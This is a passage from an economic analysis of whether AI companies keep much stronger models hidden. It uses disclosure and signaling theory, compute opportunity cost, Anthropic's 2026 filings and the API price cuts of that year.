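This equilibrium is unstable. If outsiders valued silent companies at 0.25, every company below about 0.35 or above about 0.90 would stay silent, and the true average value of those companies would be 0.34. No company can keep that much value if it discloses, so soon none would disclose. If outsiders instead started a little below 0.216, fewer companies would stay silent and their average value would fall, which would lead still more to disclose until all of them did. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium if outsiders assume the worst about silent companies. The same costs can therefore lead to complete openness or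 complete secrecy, depending on what outsiders believe about silence.

The table gives the likelihood ratio of silence for the claim that a company is in the top tenth. The prior probability of this claim is 10%.

| Assumption | Who stays silent | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance that a silent company is in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of 0.1 | Below 0.2 | 0 | 0% |
| A quarter of companies have no result | Those with no result, and those with one below 0.33 | 0.47 | 5% |
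| Cost of 0.8*x*², both ends silent | Below 0.28 and above 0.97 | 0.90 | 9% |
| Cost of 0.8*x*², nobody discloses | Everyone | 1 | 10% |

Silence rules out a top model if the cost of revealing it is fixed, but is almost no evidence either way if that cost rises steeply. Silence is not evidence for a top model in any of these examples, so they don't support the suspicion that a silent company must be hiding one.

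In less artificial models, too, firms sometimes withhold their best news. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which another party can harm the firm and is more likely to do so after good news. In some equilibria, the firm discloses only moderate results. A regulator who might restrict an AI model after an alarming test would be such a party. Verrecchia analyzes two competing producers, one of which learns that demand is unusually strong and keeps quiet so that its rival will produce too little. The firm also hides very bad news, but only because the model allows negative prices, as when someone pays a firm to store radioactive waste. The result about bad news therefore doesn't apply to AI companies.

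Whether a company reveals a result depends a lot on how rivals would react. According to Smith, firms tend to disclose news that discourages competitors, such as major progress on a technology of their own, and to hide news that encourages them, such as strong demand for a product they all sell. An AI result could discourage rivals who think they cannot catch up, and they may then invest elsewhere. It could also encourage them to invest in a new training method by showing that it works. SemiAnalysis describes leads that rivals identify and copy, which suggests that this second reaction is common. That would favor secrecy, at least about methods.

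I would not rely heavily on any one of these models, because Verrecchia warns in his survey that their results are highly sensitive to the assumptions.

Smith cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that such models also cannot explain how often managers volunteer bad news.

### Money, staff and prestige

AI companies have strong reasons to show off their best technology. They need investors' money for chips and compete for a small number of researchers, and a famous result helps them attract both. The argument for disclosure assumes that a company cares what outsiders think of it now, and Verrecchia gives a planned sale of shares as one good reason to care.

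Suppose these benefits recover half the cost of disclosure, so that the net cost is 0.4*x*². The best company now keeps 0.6 if it discloses, which beats the 0.5 it would get if everyone were silent, so universal silence cannot last. Partial silence cannot last either. Better companies again keep more by disclosing, so there would have to be a single threshold *T* at which disclosure and silence are equally good, meaning *T* − 0.4*T*² = *T*/2. The only solution other than 0 is 1.25, which exceeds the best company's value of 1, so every company discloses. With a cost of this form, the best companies can stay silent only if disclosure would cost the very best one at least half its value, after counting the benefits.

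The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit this reply well, because both OpenAI and Anthropic advertised results from models that nobody could buy. Proofs are also fairly safe to publish, since rivals cannot distill a model from a handful of them and attackers cannot use them to break into computers. But the record leaves out any equally strong models that companies kept quiet about.

The pressure to disclose also varies over time. A company about to raise money has more to gain from an announcement than one that has just raised it, so silence before a funding round is better evidence of having little to show than silence after one. Even then, the company may not need to tell the public, because it can demonstrate a withheld model to investors and recruits under confidentiality agreements, and so raise money and hire without alerting rivals or regulators.

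### Announcements that are hard to fake

When a company does announce something, outsiders have to decide whether to believe it. Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signaling deals with qualities that nobody can observe directly. In Spence's best-known example, talented workers get more education to show employers that they are talented. This works only if education is easier or less expensive for them than for other workers.

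Suppose a reputation for having a strong model is worth $100 million, and a demonstration costs $20 million for a company that has such a model and $500 million for a company that doesn't. Only the company with the strong model will stage the demonstration, so outsiders can infer that whoever stages it has one. If the weak company could stage it for $50 million, both companies would, and outsiders couldn't tell from the demonstration which one had the strong model.

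A proof of a famous conjecture comes close to the ideal signal because others can check it, and a company without a capable model would have to get a correct proof some other way, perhaps by paying experts for years with no guarantee of success. Test scores are weaker evidence when the company runs the tests itself and nobody else can use the model. They are harder to fake when an outside group runs the tests, as ARC Prize did for o3, or when selected partners can try the model on their own work.

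An executive risks almost nothing by dropping a hint, whether or not it is true. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Patients cannot check this claim because it is unclear what "best" means. Altman's remark that OpenAI had "better models" is uncheckable for the same reason. Grossman's usual remedy for qualities that are hard to describe is a warranty against breakdown, but a company cannot offer customers a warranty on a model it doesn't sell.

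Statements that no one can check, and that carry no penalty if false, can still convey a little. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much in 1982. In a version that Verrecchia sets out, a company knows a quality between 0 and 1 and wants listeners to overestimate it by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, the company can credibly say only whether the quality is above or below 0.3. Listeners who hear "above" guess 0.65, and those who hear "below" guess 0.15. A company at exactly 0.3 wants them to guess 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't prefer either message. Listeners can't trust anything much more precise, because the company would shade it upward. If the company wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, listeners should ignore what it says. A chief executive who is raising money probably wants to exaggerate a lot.

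Refusing to sell a valuable model means giving up revenue, but the refusal is not a costly signal either, because a company without such a model loses nothing by claiming to withhold one.

### When to release

A company that has disclosed a model still has to decide when to sell it. Economists have mostly studied a related question, which is how much an established firm gains from inventing something new. The idea now known as the replacement effect goes back to *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962). A firm that already dominates a market gains less from a better product, because the new profits partly replace those it was already making.

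Suppose the leading AI company makes a profit of $100 million a month and a challenger makes $20 million. If the leader releases a better model, its profit will rise to $130 million and the challenger's will fall to $10 million. If the challenger releases an equally good model first, its profit will rise to $70 million and the leader's will fall to $50 million. Releasing the model is worth $30 million a month to the leader and $50 million to the challenger when neither expects the other to release first. If another month of testing would save either company $40 million in accidents and lawsuits, the leader will do the extra testing and the challenger will release immediately.

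If the challenger is about to launch, the leader instead compares $130 million with $50 million, so moving first is worth $80 million to the leader. It is worth $60 million to the challenger. This is preemption, which Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analyzed for patents in 1982. The leader has more at stake whenever the two companies' combined profits are higher with the leader ahead, as they are here ($140 million against $120 million). So the same company might withhold a model for months and then release it unchanged within days. A long wait may reveal more about how threatened the company feels than about how good the model is.

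Other economists soon challenged the prediction that leaders win such races. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, traced it to an assumption that firms cannot sell their patents. If they can, a challenger that is better at research always wins. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, found that when the outcome of research is uncertain, the established firm gets the patent "less often than not". By contrast, *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that even a tiny lead deters a rival in models where effort leads predictably to discovery. AI companies do not know exactly when their rivals will finish a model or how good it will be, so a leader can misjudge how long it is safe to wait.

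A firm can use a patent to block rivals even if it never uses the invention, but training a model doesn't block anyone. An AI company has to put its model on sale to win customers before a rival does, so preemption is a reason to release a finished model rather than hide it.

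## Does selling access show that internal use is worth less?

The strongest market argument against a large hidden advantage is that a company with a vastly better model would keep its chips for its own use instead of renting them to customers. AI companies compete hard to sell access, so by this argument none of them has such a model.

In Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, the analyst Ben Thompson explained why the cost that matters is opportunity cost, the value of a chip's next best use. Electricity costs little compared with AI chips, so anyone who owns the chips will keep them running and only has to decide whose work they do.

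### The last hour and the average hour

Suppose a company has *H* chip-hours to use this month (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour) and sells *s* of them as access to its models. Let *m* be the margin on the last hour sold, meaning what customers pay minus the extra cost of serving them. Let *v* be what the company gains from the last hour it uses itself. If *v* is higher than *m*, the company should move an hour from customers to internal work. If *m* is higher, it should move one the other way. A company that divides its chips to make the most profit therefore stops where:

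*m*(*s*) = *v*(*H* − *s*)

It sells nothing at all only if every hour, including the least useful one, is worth more inside the company than outside.

For example, a company might have 100 million chip-hours and earn a margin of $4 on each one it sells. It does its most valuable internal work first. The first internal hour is worth $10, and the value drops by $0.20 with each further million hours. After 30 million hours, another internal hour is worth $4, the same as the margin from selling it, so the company sells the other 70 million.

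Suppose a second company has a much stronger withheld model, and its first internal hour is worth $40. The value of each further hour drops faster, by $1.20 per million hours, perhaps because few problems need so strong a model and staff can check only so many results. That value also falls to $4 after 30 million hours. The second company therefore sells as much as the first, at the same price, even though its internal work is worth $660 million a month and the first company's is worth only $210 million.

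A third company has a withheld model that makes each chip-hour it uses internally worth four times what one is worth to the first company. It still sells more than half its chip-hours.

| Company | First internal hour | Last internal hour | Average internal hour | Used internally | Sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No withheld model | $10 | $4 | $7 | 30 million | 70 million |
| Strong withheld model, useful for few tasks | $40 | $4 | $22 | 30 million | 70 million |
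| Withheld model four times as valuable at every hour | $40 | $4 | $22 | 45 million | 55 million |

An outsider can infer the value of the last internal hour from the $4 margin. The margin doesn't limit what the average hour is worth or show whether a better model exists.

The argument does count against the extreme claim that the company has a hidden model that can do unlimited amounts of very valuable work without waiting for experiments or needing anyone to check the results. If all 100 million hours were worth $40 inside the company, it would sell none of them, so continued sales are good evidence against such a model. However, few people who suspect a large gap claim that such a model exists.

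Selling access is even weaker evidence that internal use is worth less when the company can rent more chips. It then doesn't have to choose between customers and research, because it can add chips to both until the last chip-hour in each is worth only its rental price. The value of the last chip-hour used internally then depends on the price of chips, however good the model is.

### The "too valuable to sell" debate

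Microsoft has openly put its own work ahead of customers'. Thompson quotes its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, telling investors that new chips go first to Microsoft's own Copilot products, then to research and development, and that Azure, the company's cloud business, gets the rest. Hood added that if Azure had received all the chips that came online in the previous two quarters, its growth would have been over 40%. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the same call that the company's own products have higher margins and keep customers longer. So Microsoft turned cloud customers away for reasons that didn't depend on having a secret model.

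Thompson applied the same reasoning to Claude Mythos Preview a week after Anthropic announced it. Anthropic was already short of chips for the models it was selling. Offering Mythos widely would have made the shortage worse, especially on subscription plans, where customers don't pay for each use. Withholding it also made distillation harder. Thompson didn't dismiss Anthropic's security concerns, but Anthropic would have had these commercial reasons to withhold Mythos even without them. On this account, opportunity cost is a reason to withhold a strong model, whereas in the market argument it is a reason to think that no such model exists.

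Alex Kantrowitz argued in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* that a company's best strategy depends on its lead over its rivals. A company with a long lead should sell its models at a high markup. If several companies are roughly tied, each should sell products built on its models. A company with a narrow lead, as Kantrowitz thought OpenAI and Anthropic had, may do best to keep its strongest model to itself and use it to build products that competitors can't match.

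If Kantrowitz is right, a company that sells its best model to everyone may be far ahead, which is nearly the reverse of the market argument. But a lead over rivals is different from a gap between a company's internal and public models. Two companies could each have a withheld model a year ahead of their products and still be level. Kantrowitz also called the scenario unlikely, because withholding the best models would probably demolish a company's API revenue just as it prepared to sell shares, and because Sam Altman had rejected the idea in an interview that week, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

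Financial trading is a clearer case for keeping a model private, because a trading advantage loses value when others share it. Suppose a model reads company earnings reports well enough to make $100 million a year for one firm. If five firms have it, they compete for the same trades and might make only $8 million each. The AI company could charge the five at most $40 million a year in total, so selling to all of them would lose at least $60 million a year. Drug discovery is similar in one respect, since only the first company to find a molecule can patent it.

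One reply is that the owners of shopping centres rent space to shops and cafés instead of running them, because running a shop takes skills that a landlord lacks. Similarly, an AI company that designs a promising drug still has to get it through clinical trials. This reply is weaker for trading, because AI companies already employ good programmers and could hire experienced traders, and a successful trading desk makes much more money than a café. If rivals can match the model within a year, the company also has only that year to build a business they can't catch.

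Even if the trading argument is right, it doesn't predict that AI companies will stop selling access. A trading strategy earns less on each additional dollar as its own trades move prices, so a company could run a very profitable trading desk on 2% of its chips and rent out the rest.

### What Anthropic's filings show

In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. A November amendment added third-quarter results. Revenue that quarter was $16.96 billion, and compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. In the second quarter Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

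These totals combine customers' work with Anthropic's own. An outsider can split them only by assuming a margin on sales. The blogger thomaaaskirk, in *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, cites estimates that Anthropic keeps 70% of its revenue after paying for the compute that serves customers. If that was true in the second quarter, serving customers cost 30% of the $11.6 billion in revenue, or $3.5 billion. That would be 62% of the compute bill, with the other $2.1 billion going to research and everything else. But each ten-point change in the assumed margin moves the customers' share by about twenty points, to 83% at a margin of 60% and 41% at a margin of 80%.

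Disclosures by the companies that supply Anthropic's chips don't make it much clearer how Anthropic divides its computing capacity between customers and research. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found that the two largest arrangements, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only inside larger totals. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), does name its deal, under which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. That payment is for capacity that Anthropic can use for either purpose.

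Google's example suggests that renting out chips doesn't mean a company lacks a better use for them. Google has agreed to sell Anthropic about $121.3 billion of cloud services, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Yet Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis ranking in October 2026, while only selected users had access to it.

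Anthropic's statements also conflict with the argument. According to Rijo, the company wrote in its amended filing that it might "imminently" meet its internal definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with Anthropic claiming that it would lose to rivals if it failed. A company about to sell shares has a motive to make its research sound valuable. Still, Anthropic earned $17 billion from customers in a quarter, so it evidently sees no contradiction between selling a lot of access and expecting a lot from internal use.

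### Other reasons to keep selling

A company may need money now, while research pays off later. Suppose a company is so short of cash that it values a dollar today as much as $1.50 next year. It will accept a $4 margin from a customer even if using the same hour for research would yield $5 next year, and it will stop selling only when the last hour used internally is worth $6 next year. Sales would then make internal work look less valuable than it is.

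This explanation seems weak for Anthropic in late 2026. Mowshowitz pointed out that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But the company also had $69.8 billion of compute and other commitments due within twelve months, and investors in a new share offering pay close attention to revenue growth. Other AI companies may be under more pressure.

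Long contracts with customers could also force a company to keep selling after it had found a better use for its chips, but they don't bind Anthropic much. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stressed that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. By Sacra's figures, its contracted future revenue was $13.8 billion at the end of September, less than its revenue in the previous three months. Its long contracts are mostly with suppliers, and in total it has committed about $895.4 billion. Anthropic owes that money however it uses the chips, so these contracts affect the choice between customers and research only by making its need for cash more urgent.

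A more serious objection is that companies don't have to sell the model they use. Suppose an older model completes ten jobs per chip-hour and customers pay $0.50 for each, or $5 an hour. A new model is better but completes only two jobs per chip-hour, and customers will pay $1.50 for each, or $3 an hour. The company earns more by selling the old model, even if its own researchers find the new one worth $20 an hour. Outsiders then see the company eagerly renting out chips, but none of those chips run its best model. In August 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had better models but lacked the capacity to offer them, which fits this case.

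The formula also assumes that a company can move chips between jobs. Some chips suit training better than serving, and engineers need time to adapt software to a different kind of chip. Anthropic has reduced this problem with a system that assigns work across four makers' chips, but building it took "years of significant investment", according to the filing quoted by Forlini. If a company with less flexible chips discovered a much better internal use for them, its sales might not change for months. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for only 42 days before the announcement, which may have been too short to see any shift.

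These companies also have aims other than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose, in this case the responsible development of AI. A company might sell access because it thinks wide use is good for people, or withhold a profitable model because it thinks the model is dangerous. In either case, we can't infer from its sales what an hour of internal use is worth.

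The known windows include four cases of a company with a stronger withheld model, counting OpenAI and Anthropic separately in the autumn of 2026, and in all four the company kept selling access. A common rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a probability of 5/6, or 0.83, that a company with such a model keeps selling. A company without one is almost certain to keep selling. Continued selling therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.83, which would lower a 50% belief in a large gap to 45%. The true ratio could be closer to 1, because we would also see four out of four if such companies always kept selling. The estimate applies to large gaps only if the gaps in those windows were large, and nobody outside the companies has measured them.

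### If a company cut its sales

A sudden change in how much a company sells would be more informative than the amount itself. If the first company in the example acquired the third company's model, it would cut its sales from 70 million chip-hours to 55 million while customers were still willing to pay $4. An outsider could look for tighter usage limits, waiting lists, or revenue that falls while the compute bill rises.

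Each of these has innocent explanations. Microsoft limited its cloud sales to supply its own office software. A company may divert chips to training its next model for a few months, even if that model turns out to be an ordinary improvement. Suppliers can also take chips back, and either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their agreement with 90 days' notice. A cut would be more suspicious if the company had plenty of chips, released no new product or model in the following months, and was still renting extra capacity at high prices.

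Something like the predicted signal appeared in the spring of 2026. Stratechery reported that on the weekend after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, users complained that the company had made Claude worse over the previous month or so. That month overlaps the known window. But Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second, and a rush of new customers could have caused the same shortage of chips. The complaints are also not proof that Claude had become worse.

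The third-quarter accounts are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Moving chips from customers to internal research could have caused this, and the company was testing unreleased versions of Claude that summer. But Anthropic blamed $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which it said cost "significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. If the premium was 50%, the same chips would have cost $3.3 billion at the usual rate, and revenue per dollar would have been $2.07, so the premium alone could explain the fall. If the premium was 20%, more than half of the fall would need another explanation. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, which would account for part of the remainder.

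## What API prices show

Prices are more detailed evidence than the fact that a company sells access. By late November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for their best public models. Whether matching prices are evidence against a secret advantage depends on what determines a model's price.

### What price competition predicts

Suppose a rival's model costs *c* dollars per million tokens to serve, and customers value the leader's released model at *d* dollars more than the rival's. The rival can cut its price to *c* before it starts losing money. Customers will then pay the leader at most *d* more than that, so the leader can charge about:

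price = *c* + *d*

If *c* is $2 and *d* is $8, the leader can charge $10. At $10.50, a customer would have to pay $8.50 more than the rival charges for something worth only $8 more, and would switch to the rival. At $9, the leader would give up a dollar without gaining anything.

Now suppose the leader finishes a model that customers would value at $100 more than the rival's, and keeps it in-house. Customers still have the same two products to choose from, so the price stays at $10. If the rival then improves its own model until *d* is only $3, the leader has to cut its price to $5, even though its unreleased model is much better. If the two released models are equally good, *d* is zero and both sell for about what they cost to serve. So we should expect prices to converge whenever released models are similar, whether or not a company is withholding a better one.

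The formula also leaves out the leader's own costs, which only have to be below $10. A leader that halves its costs can keep the saving until the rival cuts its costs the same way.

Customers value models differently, which complicates the calculation of the leader's price, but the withheld model still doesn't affect it. Suppose the rival charges $2 and the leader's cost is $3. Half the leader's customers value its model at $8 more than the rival's, and the other half at only $2 more. At $10, the leader sells to the first half and earns $7 on each sale. At $4, it sells to everyone but earns only $1 on each sale. It will charge $10 and lose the second half because that earns more in total.

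### How a withheld model could still move prices

A withheld model can affect prices indirectly, for instance by using up chips. In the earlier example, a model that made internal work four times as valuable cut a company's sales from 70 million chip-hours to 55 million. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 1% price increase reduces sales by roughly 1%. If that holds here, the price would have to rise by about 27% to bring demand down to 55 million chip-hours.

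Distillation from a withheld model has the opposite effect, because it makes the cheaper model surprisingly good for its price. But distillation produces a new model, so it cannot explain a price cut on one that is already on sale. To cause such a cut, the withheld model would have to improve the software that runs the existing model. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes a public model doing this kind of work. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the low-level code that runs on OpenAI's chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. It also ran experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

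A leader might also try to drive its rivals out of the market before it launches a much better model, by selling below their costs for a while and raising its prices once they quit. I doubt this would work against open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies serving models by December 2025, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same open models. If one host quits, another can download the same weights, so the leader would have to keep its prices low.

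| Effect of the withheld model | Price movement to expect | Ordinary causes of the same movement |
|---|---|---|
| Uses chips that served customers | The owner's prices rise, or its usage limits tighten | More customers, a large training run, costlier chips |
| Trains or improves public models | New models are unusually good for their price, or serving costs fall | A public teacher model, better training methods, newer chips, better software |
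| Gives its owner a reason to remove rivals | Prices fall below rivals' costs, then rise after they quit | A fight for market share, or a wish to show growth before selling stock |

Since a withheld model can push prices up or down, almost any movement fits some story about one.

### What the data looked like before the price war

Demirer and colleagues took their price data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. The data start in July 2023 and are daily from November 2024. They also had usage records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, for July 2023 to June 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software firms, so the Azure records are a useful check on how larger companies behave.

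The average price that OpenRouter's users paid hardly changed during 2025, staying close to $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Closed models mostly kept their launch prices, and new versions tended to launch at the old version's price. In a given week, 1.8% of closed-model listings changed price, compared with 5.5% for open models. Weighted by use, the figures were 0.9% and 10.5%. Meanwhile, the lowest price for GPT-4's level of ability fell about a thousandfold in two years. Customers kept paying roughly the same amount per token but got much better models.

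Demirer and colleagues also tested how well ability explains price, using 152 models and Artificial Analysis's index. Each additional point on the index was associated with a 3.9% higher price, but the index score alone explained only 10% of the variation in log prices. Adding whether a model was open, whether it could reason at length and how much text it could take in raised this to 42%. Open models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same score, but closed models kept most of the traffic. Customers must have been paying for something the index misses, such as reliability or a trusted name, which belongs in *d*. Since measured ability explains so little of the price of models on sale, prices probably reveal little about the ability of unreleased ones.

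OpenRouter has occasionally revealed an unreleased model more directly. Some companies test new models there under false names, and one called Optimus Alpha turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But a company that lets the public test a model is probably about to sell it, so these tests usually reveal a model only shortly before its release.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) covered a longer period, combining 62 launch and list prices from 2020 to 2026 with a snapshot of 318 models on OpenRouter. Du fitted a constant percentage rate of decline to each of three price tiers. Prices halved every 1.10 years for models under $0.50 per million tokens read, and every 1.55 years for those between $0.50 and $5. Above $5, which Du calls the flagship tier, the fitted half-life was 3.59 years, but the curve explained only 3% of the variation, so there was no clear trend.

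I would be careful with that flagship result. Du defines the tiers by price, so a model whose price falls to $5 leaves the top tier, which makes the tier's prices look more stable than those of the models in it. The tier also excludes GPT-5.2, at $1.75, and Claude Opus 4.6, at exactly $5, though both were much closer to what people usually mean by a flagship than o1-pro, which cost $150.

Du compares OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which cost $15 per million tokens read, with R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek later offered at $0.55. Du concluded that the premium on reasoning had reflected market power, since nobody could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. But DeepSeek may instead have built a model that was cheaper to run. In either case, OpenAI could no longer charge so much because customers could buy a competing product.

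List prices are also a poor guide to what customers pay. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) compared the cost of running eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks. In 55 of the 252 pairwise comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% lower than GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22% more over all the tasks ($643 against $527). The main reason is that models write different amounts of hidden reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for every token of it. On one mathematics problem, GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Leaving out the cost of reasoning removed 70% of the reversals.

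So the difference between what two companies charge for the same job can be much larger or smaller than the difference between their posted prices.

### From dearer flagships to cuts of 80%

Prices were stable in 2025, but the best models became more expensive in the spring of 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April at twice the list price of GPT-5.4, and in June Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5 at twice the rate for its Opus models. Prices then fell quickly. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) traces most of the price changes from June to October.

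| Date in 2026 | Model | Price to read / write a million tokens | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | Twice GPT-5.4 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | Twice the Opus models |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | 80% cut |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | Down from $5 / $30, for three months |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | Same as Fable 5, but 75% less for rereading stored text |
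| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | Same as Fable 5.1 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | Half the discounted price of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | At most half the price of GPT-5.6 Luna |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 20% below Opus 5 |
| 27 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | At most half the price of GPT-5.6 Terra |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 20% below Fable 5.1 |
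| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | 20% below GPT-6 Astra |

Even the size of the April increase depends on how it is measured. The list price rose by 100%. OpenRouter (2026) compared requests of similar length from the three days before the launch and four days after it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor* gives the real increase as 49% to 92%. Artificial Analysis, which measures the cost of completing a set of test tasks, put the increase at only about 20%, because GPT-5.5 needed fewer tokens per task. An outsider who wanted to treat the increase as a sign of scarce chips at OpenAI would first have to decide how large it was.

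The cuts have several ordinary explanations. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reported in July that Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot had all released cheaper competing models within eight days. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also pointed to pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek had been selling its small V4 Flash model since April for $0.14 per million input tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna originally cost $1, so it made sense only for customers who thought it was worth at least $0.86 more than V4 Flash. The cut to $0.20 reduced that difference to $0.06.

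Both companies said that their models had become cheaper to run. This is plausible, but OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.6 don't come close to an 80% saving. Together, the 20% reduction in serving cost and the 15% gain in efficiency would cut costs by about 30%, assuming neither figure already includes the other. Other improvements that OpenAI mentioned but didn't quantify could account for some of the rest, as could a thinner profit margin. In *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026), Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business spending management company Ramp, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war that was reducing their ability to profit from AI.

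Prices fell most for the cheapest models. Between June and September, the price of OpenAI's smallest model fell by 90% for input and 92% for output. The prices of the two companies' most expensive models fell by 20% between September and November. Price competition would produce this pattern, because cheap models have more close substitutes than the best ones do.

OpenAI discounted GPT-5.6 Sol on 21 August and released GPT-6 Astra 13 days later, but the timing is weak evidence that the cut signalled the release. OpenAI was releasing models so often that about half of all days between late June and mid-November were followed by a release within 13 days.

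A more interesting clue is that some cheaper models outperformed more expensive ones. On 22 September, three weeks after releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 at 40% of Fable 5.1's price, and Opus 5.5 was better on most tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists scores of 45.5% for Opus 5.5 and 32.4% for Fable 5.1 on one set of coding tasks. Opus 5.5 might have learned from an unreleased model that was better than Fable 5.1. Better training could also explain its scores, since a company can improve a copy by letting it practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. The price and scores make it likely that Anthropic already had a better model when it launched Fable 5.1, but that model may just have been Opus 5.5.

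Woolf called GPT-6 Sol "a dud". A week later, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol at the same prices, $2 and $10, and Woolf found the new model comparable to Astra. OpenAI was almost certainly already testing GPT-6.1 Sol when it launched GPT-6 Sol.

### Prices in the known windows

In August 2025, OpenAI had its olympiad model and, according to Altman, other models better than GPT-5. It launched GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same prices Google was charging for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Average prices in the OpenRouter data stayed in their usual range.

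Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview between 24 February and 7 April 2026, when the company's best public model was Opus 4.6, priced at $5 for reading and $25 for writing. Chen and colleagues' price list and Du's snapshot both date from late March, within that period. Adding the reading and writing prices, as Chen and colleagues did, gives $30 for Opus 4.6, $15.75 for GPT-5.2 and $14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic charged the same price for Opus 4.5 the previous November and for Opus 5 in July, so charging about twice as much as its competitors does not show that it had a special unreleased model.

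A price that doesn't change for six weeks is only weak evidence against a large hidden gap. At the 2025 rate, a closed model has a 1.8% chance of changing price in a given week, so it has a 90% chance of keeping its price for six weeks. Even if a large hidden gap doubled the weekly rate, that chance would be 80%. The likelihood ratio of an unchanged price is then 0.89, which would lower a 50% belief in a large gap to 47%.

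When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its *Project Glasswing* page listed a price for selected partners of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so this wasn't quite a market price. The programme had 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, so the credits came to a little under $2 million each on average, and some partners may not have paid anything for months.

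The price of this level of ability also fell quickly. On 9 June, 63 days later, Anthropic offered the same partners Mythos 5 for $10 and $50, 60% less than Mythos Preview, and described it as comparable or somewhat stronger. We can't tell whether the $25 price reflected a model that was expensive to run, a shortage of chips, or the fact that nobody else sold anything like it.

Since June, Anthropic has charged vetted users the same for Mythos as it charges everyone else for Fable, so they pay nothing extra for the abilities that Fable's filters block. In November both models cost $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. If a company doesn't charge more for restricted abilities when it sells them, its public prices are unlikely to reflect abilities it doesn't sell at all.

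The autumn of 2026 provides the strongest evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic can charge low, similar prices while holding back unreleased models. The deepest cuts came between late July and the end of September, some before and some after the two companies began announcing mathematical results from unreleased models. More followed in the window that began on 16 October, including one that EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026) reported on 27 October. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the price of its best public model to 20% below OpenAI's on 9 November. Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Anthropic's model, a week before Mills's report on both companies' unreleased models.

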